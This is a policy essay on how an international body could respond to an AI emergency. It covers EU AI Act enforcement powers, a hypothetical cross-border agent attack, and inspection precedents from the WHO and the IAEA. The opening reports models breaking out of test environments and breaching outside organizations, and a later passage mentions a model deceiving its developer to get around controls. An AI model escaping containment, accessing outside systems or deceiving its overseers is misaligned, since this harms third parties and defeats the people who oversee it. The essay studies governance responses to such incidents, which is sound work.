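In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. At the end of that month Anthropic, a developer in San Francisco, said that its Claude models had gained access to three outside organizations during tests. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that both companies briefed the European Commission before they went public. China gave the WHO no such notice in December 2019.

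The Commission's AI Office gained enforcement powers over the makers of general-purpose models on 2 August. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains what the AI Act now lets it do:

- Under Article 91 it can demand documents and information.
- Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model, with help from independent experts, and demand technical access that may extend to source code.
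- Under Article 93 it can require a company to reduce a risk or, in the extreme case, to withdraw a model from the European market.

The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. The maximum for refusing information or access is 1% or €7.5 million. Detailed rules on how companies must open their models to evaluators took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

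By late August the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about their incidents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. The office's questions to developers include whether their models run in environments the models cannot break out of.

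On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). More than four months after the disclosures, the Commission, which can fine both companies, has not opened a formal case against either. The WHO took 30 days to declare an emergency over COVID-19. The comparison is a little unfair, because a regulator has to give a company a proper hearing before punishing it, which the WHO did not have to do before issuing a warning. But it suggests that legal powers alone do not make an institution act quickly.

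The AI Act may not apply, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. Some lawyers told Euronews that this put the incidents outside the Act, but the people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the legal question as open. The question matters for any AI emergency body because the most capable models spend their first months inside the developer. If a body's mandate began only when a company released a model, it would have no authority over the most worrying ones.

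### A hypothetical emergency: detection and verification

In a hypothetical case, hospitals and ports in Portugal, Kenya and Malaysia lose control of their computers over one weekend. The pattern suggests an AI agent, and some of the traffic leads back to servers that a leading American developer uses for an unreleased model. In a second version, the developer is Chinese. In both, an AI emergency body has the powers that the WHO had in 2020. It can demand answers and declare an emergency, but it cannot give the developer orders or enter its premises.

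Detection would be easier than in January 2020. The WHO learned of that outbreak from a bulletin on a Wuhan website, and no other country confirmed a case until Thailand did on 13 January. The three victims in the invented case would have records of the attack from the first hour and could compare them without help from Washington or Beijing. In the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017, as Wilkinson and colleagues recount, an independent researcher stopped the spread by the first evening by buying a domain name. Investigators later blamed North Korean hackers, but the researcher had needed no help from North Korea. Stopping an attack that way takes luck nobody can count on, but outsiders can learn a lot about a cyberattack from the damage alone.

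The evidence would be split, though. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer may see its model do something dangerous without seeing the harm, which happens on other people's systems. The victims would see only the harm. Developers also tend to warn their own governments. Anthropic has promised to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" about models that need stronger security, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). China has its own incident-reporting rules, and its official guidance sorts AI incidents into four levels of severity. In both versions of the case, the implicated state would probably know more than the emergency body by Monday morning.

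Many other governments would have no established way to warn foreign governments. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, led an assessment of 24 countries based on public information. About two thirds had fairly stable arrangements for spotting AI risks, but fewer than 30% had them for passing warnings across borders. Even a weak emergency body could help here by giving the three victims a place to exchange information.

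An AI emergency would be much harder to verify than the virus was. The WHO had to wait until 11 January 2020 for the genome, but infected travellers carried the virus abroad, so a Thai scientist had already been able to sequence part of it. The victims of an AI agent would usually have only traces of what it did. The model would stay on the developer's servers, where independent laboratories abroad could not examine it.

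The developer could therefore deny responsibility, and outsiders could not easily check the denial. The denial might be true, since attackers often route traffic through other people's machines. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders cannot readily tell from a company's statements whether its safeguards work. Security agencies might have better evidence, such as intercepted communications, but they would be reluctant to reveal how they got it. The German and American intelligence claims about Chinese pressure on the WHO remain unproven for the same reason.

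Before August 2026, even the European Commission depended on the goodwill of AI companies. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency about its Claude Mythos model, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. It did offer the agency access to the model, Pisonero Hernández reported for a Brussels news service.

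An AI body would know better than the WHO where to send inspectors, if it were allowed to send them. Only a few companies can build the most capable AI models, and they need large data centres to do it. The WHO's experts, by contrast, still do not know whether to look for the origin of COVID-19 in a market, on a farm or in a laboratory. The AI body would lose this advantage once a developer published a model's weights, as many Chinese companies do. Foreign laboratories could then test the model themselves, but anyone with enough computers could be running the copy that caused the harm.

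### Expert advice and the declaration

The WHO's Emergency Committee met 22 days after the first report of COVID-19 and split evenly, partly because the Chinese data were too imprecise. Experts assessing the hypothetical AI case would have the same problem, because they would not know whether the agent was still running, whether it had copied itself or whether the developer could stop it.

The EU offers a partial model for choosing the experts. Its Scientific Panel has 60 members, who serve in a personal capacity, with no more than three from any one country, according to the European Commission. They can alert the AI Office to serious risks without being asked. The panel held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents on 9 October 2026, about ten weeks after Anthropic's disclosure, whereas an emergency body would need its experts within hours.

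The body would also struggle to find enough independent experts. Epidemiologists in dozens of countries knew how to study a coronavirus. Far fewer people have worked on the most advanced AI models, and most of them learned how at American or Chinese companies. A panel might not understand the evidence without these people, but their loyalties would be a concern if it included many of them.

The faster an AI emergency spread, the more harm each day's delay would do. In January 2020, infections doubled about every four days, so a day's delay meant about 19% more cases (2^¼ ≈ 1.19). If the number of compromised computers doubled every two hours, a rate invented for illustration, it would double 12 times in a day and grow about 4,100-fold (2¹² = 4,096). The attack would run out of vulnerable computers long before that, so a committee that met on the second day might be too late to warn anyone.

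The declaration itself might be easier to justify. Half of the Emergency Committee wanted to wait on 22 January because there were few cases abroad, whereas this emergency would start with confirmed damage in three countries. The head of the AI body could also declare an emergency without saying who had caused it, which Tedros could not do because everyone knew where the outbreak was. This would avoid a fight with Washington or Beijing on the first day, and it would be honest if the evidence was still weak, but keeping quiet after the body had good evidence would be deference.

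### Recommendations and retaliation

In January 2020 China controlled the most effective measures against the virus. Tedros's advice to other governments was not binding, and they ignored much of it. Advice would be more useful in a cyber emergency. During WannaCry, some British hospital trusts shut down their own systems because central advice had not reached them early enough. An AI emergency body could tell hospitals within hours which connections to cut and which to keep, without needing anyone's consent.

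Only the developer or its government could stop the model. The United States can act quickly. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two of its most powerful models after an order from the Commerce Department, which cited national security, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). Chinese regulators also acted quickly in early 2026, restricting the use of OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, at state-owned companies and government agencies. Zhang and colleagues report that the reason was data security.

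If the US or Chinese government agreed that a developer's model was responsible, the emergency could end sooner than any epidemic. The situation would be far worse if the government disagreed, or if the model belonged to a secret military project. The emergency body would then be asking a state to switch off something it would not admit existed.

The June order also cut off users in Europe and elsewhere, which shows what retaliation might look like. After Australia called for an inquiry into COVID-19, China put duties and restrictions on Australian exports. The United States punished the WHO by withholding money. With AI, either country could also withhold the technology. A health ministry that runs its hospitals on American models might hesitate to support a declaration against the models' developer. The European Commission warned at the time that the American controls "should not be discriminatory",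 according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026).

The American government does not appear to have responded publicly to the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, but it has been hostile to other European technology rules. On 24 July 2026 President Trump announced an investigation of the EU's trade practices over fines on American technology companies, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*. Days earlier, members of Congress had asked for an investigation aimed at the EU's rules on digital markets and online content, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*. Neither the investigation nor the request concerned the AI Act. But *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026), written for an American think tank,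 makes a similar complaint about the Act, arguing that it falls mainly on American companies and could weaken them against Chinese rivals.

The Commission sent its first AI requests about a month after Trump's announcement, so the threat of retaliation did not stop it from asking questions. It has not yet imposed a fine, which is the step most likely to provoke a response. Most countries also have much smaller markets than the EU, so they would have less to bargain with.

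### Remedies that need little consent

Verification is the hardest step in the hypothetical case, and retaliation makes it harder to act on whatever evidence there is. Reformers have suggested several ways to make an emergency body less dependent on the implicated state. Each proposal must help in this case, and a powerful state must either have some reason to accept it or be unable to prevent it.

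Reports from people outside government do well on both. The EU already lets any person or company report suspected breaches through a complaint tool, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, and JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) describes its confidential channels for employees and users. During the Wuhan outbreak, a WHO official's former classmate told the official privately that patients were flooding the hospitals. In the invented case, an engineer could tell the emergency body that the model had been running that weekend, and investigators could check the tip against the victims' records.

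A powerful state could accept this because it would hope to receive tips about its rival. The weakness is that it would also keep its own secrecy laws. Wuhan officials reprimanded Li Wenliang for warning his colleagues. An American engineer on a classified project could go to prison for doing the same, and a Chinese engineer would take at least as great a risk.

Regional bodies need even less consent. The European Commission can act for 27 countries without US or Chinese consent, much as Africa CDC can declare a health emergency without the WHO. If the global body hesitated in the hypothetical case, the EU could warn its members based on Portugal's records.

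But separate national responses leave gaps. When xAI's Grok produced a wave of sexualized fake images, Malaysia and Indonesia banned it, Britain opened an investigation and French authorities raided the offices of X. The company then blocked such images only where they were illegal, according to Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like*. The article proposes that national AI institutes, including China's, should have to exchange data within 24 to 48 hours when an AI harm crosses borders. That deadline would have been quick for an outbreak but is slow for an attack that doubles every two hours.

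A region also has less leverage over the developer of an unreleased model, because the model has no customers there yet. The region could threaten the developer's other products instead. That might work for the EU because its market is so large, but it probably would not work for Malaysia or Kenya.

### Remedies that a powerful state could block

After COVID-19, governments refused to let the WHO publish information about outbreaks without a state's approval. An AI emergency body could ask for a narrower right to publish only what victims and other outside sources gave it. The United States and China would give up little by agreeing, since the victims could publish the same records themselves. They would insist on keeping anything from the developer secret. That secrecy would not matter much in the first few hours, when other hospitals would mostly need a way to recognize the attack. The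 body would still have to leave out details that would help someone repeat the attack.

Automatic triggers would take the decision away from a divided committee or a nervous Director-General. One rule might raise the alarm when three countries confirm linked damage. Thailand, Japan and South Korea had found cases by 22 January 2020, so a similar rule would have settled the question that split the Emergency Committee. A second rule could cover silence. If the suspected developer had not shown within 12 hours that it controlled the model, the body would treat the model as out of control. The rule would have to define what counts as an answer, because China did reply to the WHO on 3 January 2020, but its briefing left out most of what mattered.

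Existing AI laws contain very few triggers that work without confirmed harm. Gomez and colleagues found only one in California's SB 53, for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. They consider an alarm justified before harm is confirmed if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the danger and its results.

A powerful state might prefer a rule to someone's judgement, because the rule would apply to its rival as well and nobody could accuse the Director-General of bias. But it would fight hard over the thresholds. Automatic alarms can also be wrong. An attacker who knew the rule could damage computers in three countries and leave false traces leading to a competitor's servers, so the trigger should declare an emergency without assigning blame.

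Changing the body's funding looks easier to negotiate. Suppose compulsory dues covered the whole budget and no state could pay more than 10% of it. If the largest payer left, the body would lose at most a tenth of its budget, whereas the WHO has had to cut its own by a fifth. Washington has complained that it pays the WHO too much, so it might welcome a cap, although a cap would also reduce its influence. Other countries would have to pay more.

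The sums need not be enormous. Pisonero Hernández reported that about 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, and according to Fortune (2026), the Commission was adding 38 people in July. Even so, Christoph thought the office was badly understaffed for its task. An emergency body would also need computing power and probably advanced AI models to analyse attacks, and American companies supply much of both. A government can't use unpaid dues as a threat if they are capped, but it could still cut off the body's computing power. Independent funding also wouldn't help the body get evidence from the developer.

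### Inspection rights and the atomic precedent

A right to inspect the developer is the only remedy that directly addresses verification. The best evidence on whether such rights work comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its standard agreement with countries that have renounced nuclear weapons lets it request a "special inspection", including at sites the government has not declared, when it thinks its information is inadequate. Its governing board reaffirmed this right in 1992, after inspectors learned that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme.

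The IAEA has rarely used its power to make special inspections. In 1992 Romania's new government invited one, which exposed work that its communist predecessor had concealed. That case was easy because the new government had no wish to protect the culprits. North Korea was a harder test. Inspectors' samples suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted, and the United States showed the IAEA's board satellite photographs of two suspected waste sites. In February 1993 the IAEA's Director General, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection of both sites.

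North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the board reported the country to the UN Security Council. North Korea suspended its withdrawal that June, and a deal with the United States the following year froze its reactor but put off the inspection. The inspectors never got the access they had asked for. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

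The right to inspect was still useful. North Korea had agreed to inspections, so the board could call its refusal a breach within weeks. China's slowness in January 2020 was much harder to call a breach, because China kept sending the WHO some information. In the invented AI case, the three victims would learn a good deal from a developer's refusal to admit inspectors, even if they did not learn what the model had done.

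The rest of the record is less encouraging. After Israel bombed a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007, Syria let inspectors visit the site once and then refused further requests. The IAEA never demanded a special inspection there. It has not tried one in the United States or China either, and both countries choose which sites to open to inspectors. The American agreement on wider access for inspectors also lets the government exclude activities of direct importance to national security. Either country would surely ask for the same exception for AI, and it could cover the model that inspectors wanted to see.

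Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that either country would agree to much. They think China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods, and that the United States has no incentive to restrain its industry through a treaty when it can regulate at home. Both might accept a narrower right of inspection. Inspectors could come only after an automatic trigger and would work on the developer's premises. They could see records of what the model did on the dates in question, but not its weights. Each country would gain the same right over its rival, which neither has now. The small number of sites would make inspections affordable.

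The EU gets access another way, by making it a condition of doing business there. Article 92 applies to American and Chinese companies without requiring their governments' agreement, so a market as large as the EU's can replace some of the consent that a treaty would need. But this gives the inspection power to the EU rather than to an international body, and the research exemption may exclude unreleased models.

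### Would a stronger body serve the strongest state?

Decentralists argue that governments should not build a central emergency body, or should at least keep it weak. Any such body would need data, money and political support from the most powerful states, so its staff would learn not to offend them. Giving it more powers would not change that dependence. The strongest state would in practice control the new powers, allowing the body to use them against weaker countries and its own rivals.

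Some of the evidence supports this. The WHO rebuked Tanzania and praised China within five months, and the IAEA demanded its contested special inspection in one of the world's most isolated countries. Taiwan was screening passengers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019 without waiting for a declaration. Many independent decisions are harder to influence than one, and if one government makes a mistake, another may not.

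The usual reply is that the WHO failed because it was weak. A right of entry might have got its staff the data they kept asking for. Other states would also have known less without the WHO's notices and hospital guidance. Taiwan's officials could read the Chinese reports themselves, but a small health ministry in Africa or the Caribbean would have had little besides news reports and Chinese statements.

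The reply is convincing about the value of a central source of information, but the WHO's weakness explains only part of what went wrong. No rule required Tedros to say he had no doubts about China's transparency. The IAEA had the right to demand a special inspection in Syria but did not use it. More legal power helps an agency only if its leaders are willing to confront a state.

How much this matters depends on what the body can do. The table assumes capture, in which the strongest state controls the body's decisions.

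| What the strongest state wants | A captured body that can only warn | A captured body that can shut systems down |
|---|---|---|
| To hide an accident at its own developer | Says nothing or reassures everyone; victims can still act on their own records | Leaves the model running; others may have no means of stopping it themselves |
| To hurt a rival's developer | Issues a false alarm, which other governments can check and ignore | Switches off the rival's models, along with the hospitals and companies that use them |
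| To keep its lead in AI | Recommends limits that others can reject | Stops development everywhere else |

A captured body that only issues warnings does harm mainly by leaving people uninformed, and it does less harm as they learn to distrust it. Distrust does not protect anyone if the body can also shut systems down. The June 2026 order shows on a small scale how one government's decision can remove a tool from users around the world, although in that case the American government was openly using its own law.

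Miotti's *Taking control* (2025) proposes the most powerful body of this kind, in a plan first written for the British AI safety summit of 2023. A multinational consortium would run the world's only project to build artificial general intelligence. It would also maintain, and test in regular drills, a "kill switch" that regulators could use to halt AI development or withdraw a model. This would be ideal for the invented emergency, because nobody would have to persuade Washington or Beijing while computers were failing. Miotti also argues that the consortium would give the world democratic oversight of a dangerous technology. But a state that captured the consortium would control both the switch and the only advanced models left.

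Whether a body that can shut AI systems down is better than one that can only warn can depend on how likely the body is to be captured. Let *p* be the chance that a body is captured, *B* its benefit if it is not, and *H* its harm if it is. Its expected value is (1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *H*. Suppose, with invented figures, that *B* is 4 and *H* is 2 for the body that can only warn, and that *B* is 10 and *H* is 20 for the one that can shut systems down. Their expected values are then 4 − 6*p* and 10 − 30*p*, so the stronger body is better only when *p* is below 0.25.

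The stronger body is probably more likely to be captured, since states will try harder to control a body that can shut down their rivals' AI systems. At a *p* of 0.2, the body that only warns is worth 2.8 and the stronger body is worth 4, but the stronger body is worth only 1 if its greater power raises *p* to 0.3. People who believe that an uncontrolled AI system could kill millions would give the power to stop one a much higher *B*, and they could reasonably accept a larger risk of capture.

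Governments could also divide the powers, so that the international body would gather evidence, publish it and issue warnings, while each state kept the means to shut down systems on its own territory. A captured body could then mislead people, but it could not shut down the systems that another country's hospitals use. The drawback is that, in the invented case, the model would keep running for as long as Washington or Beijing allowed it to.
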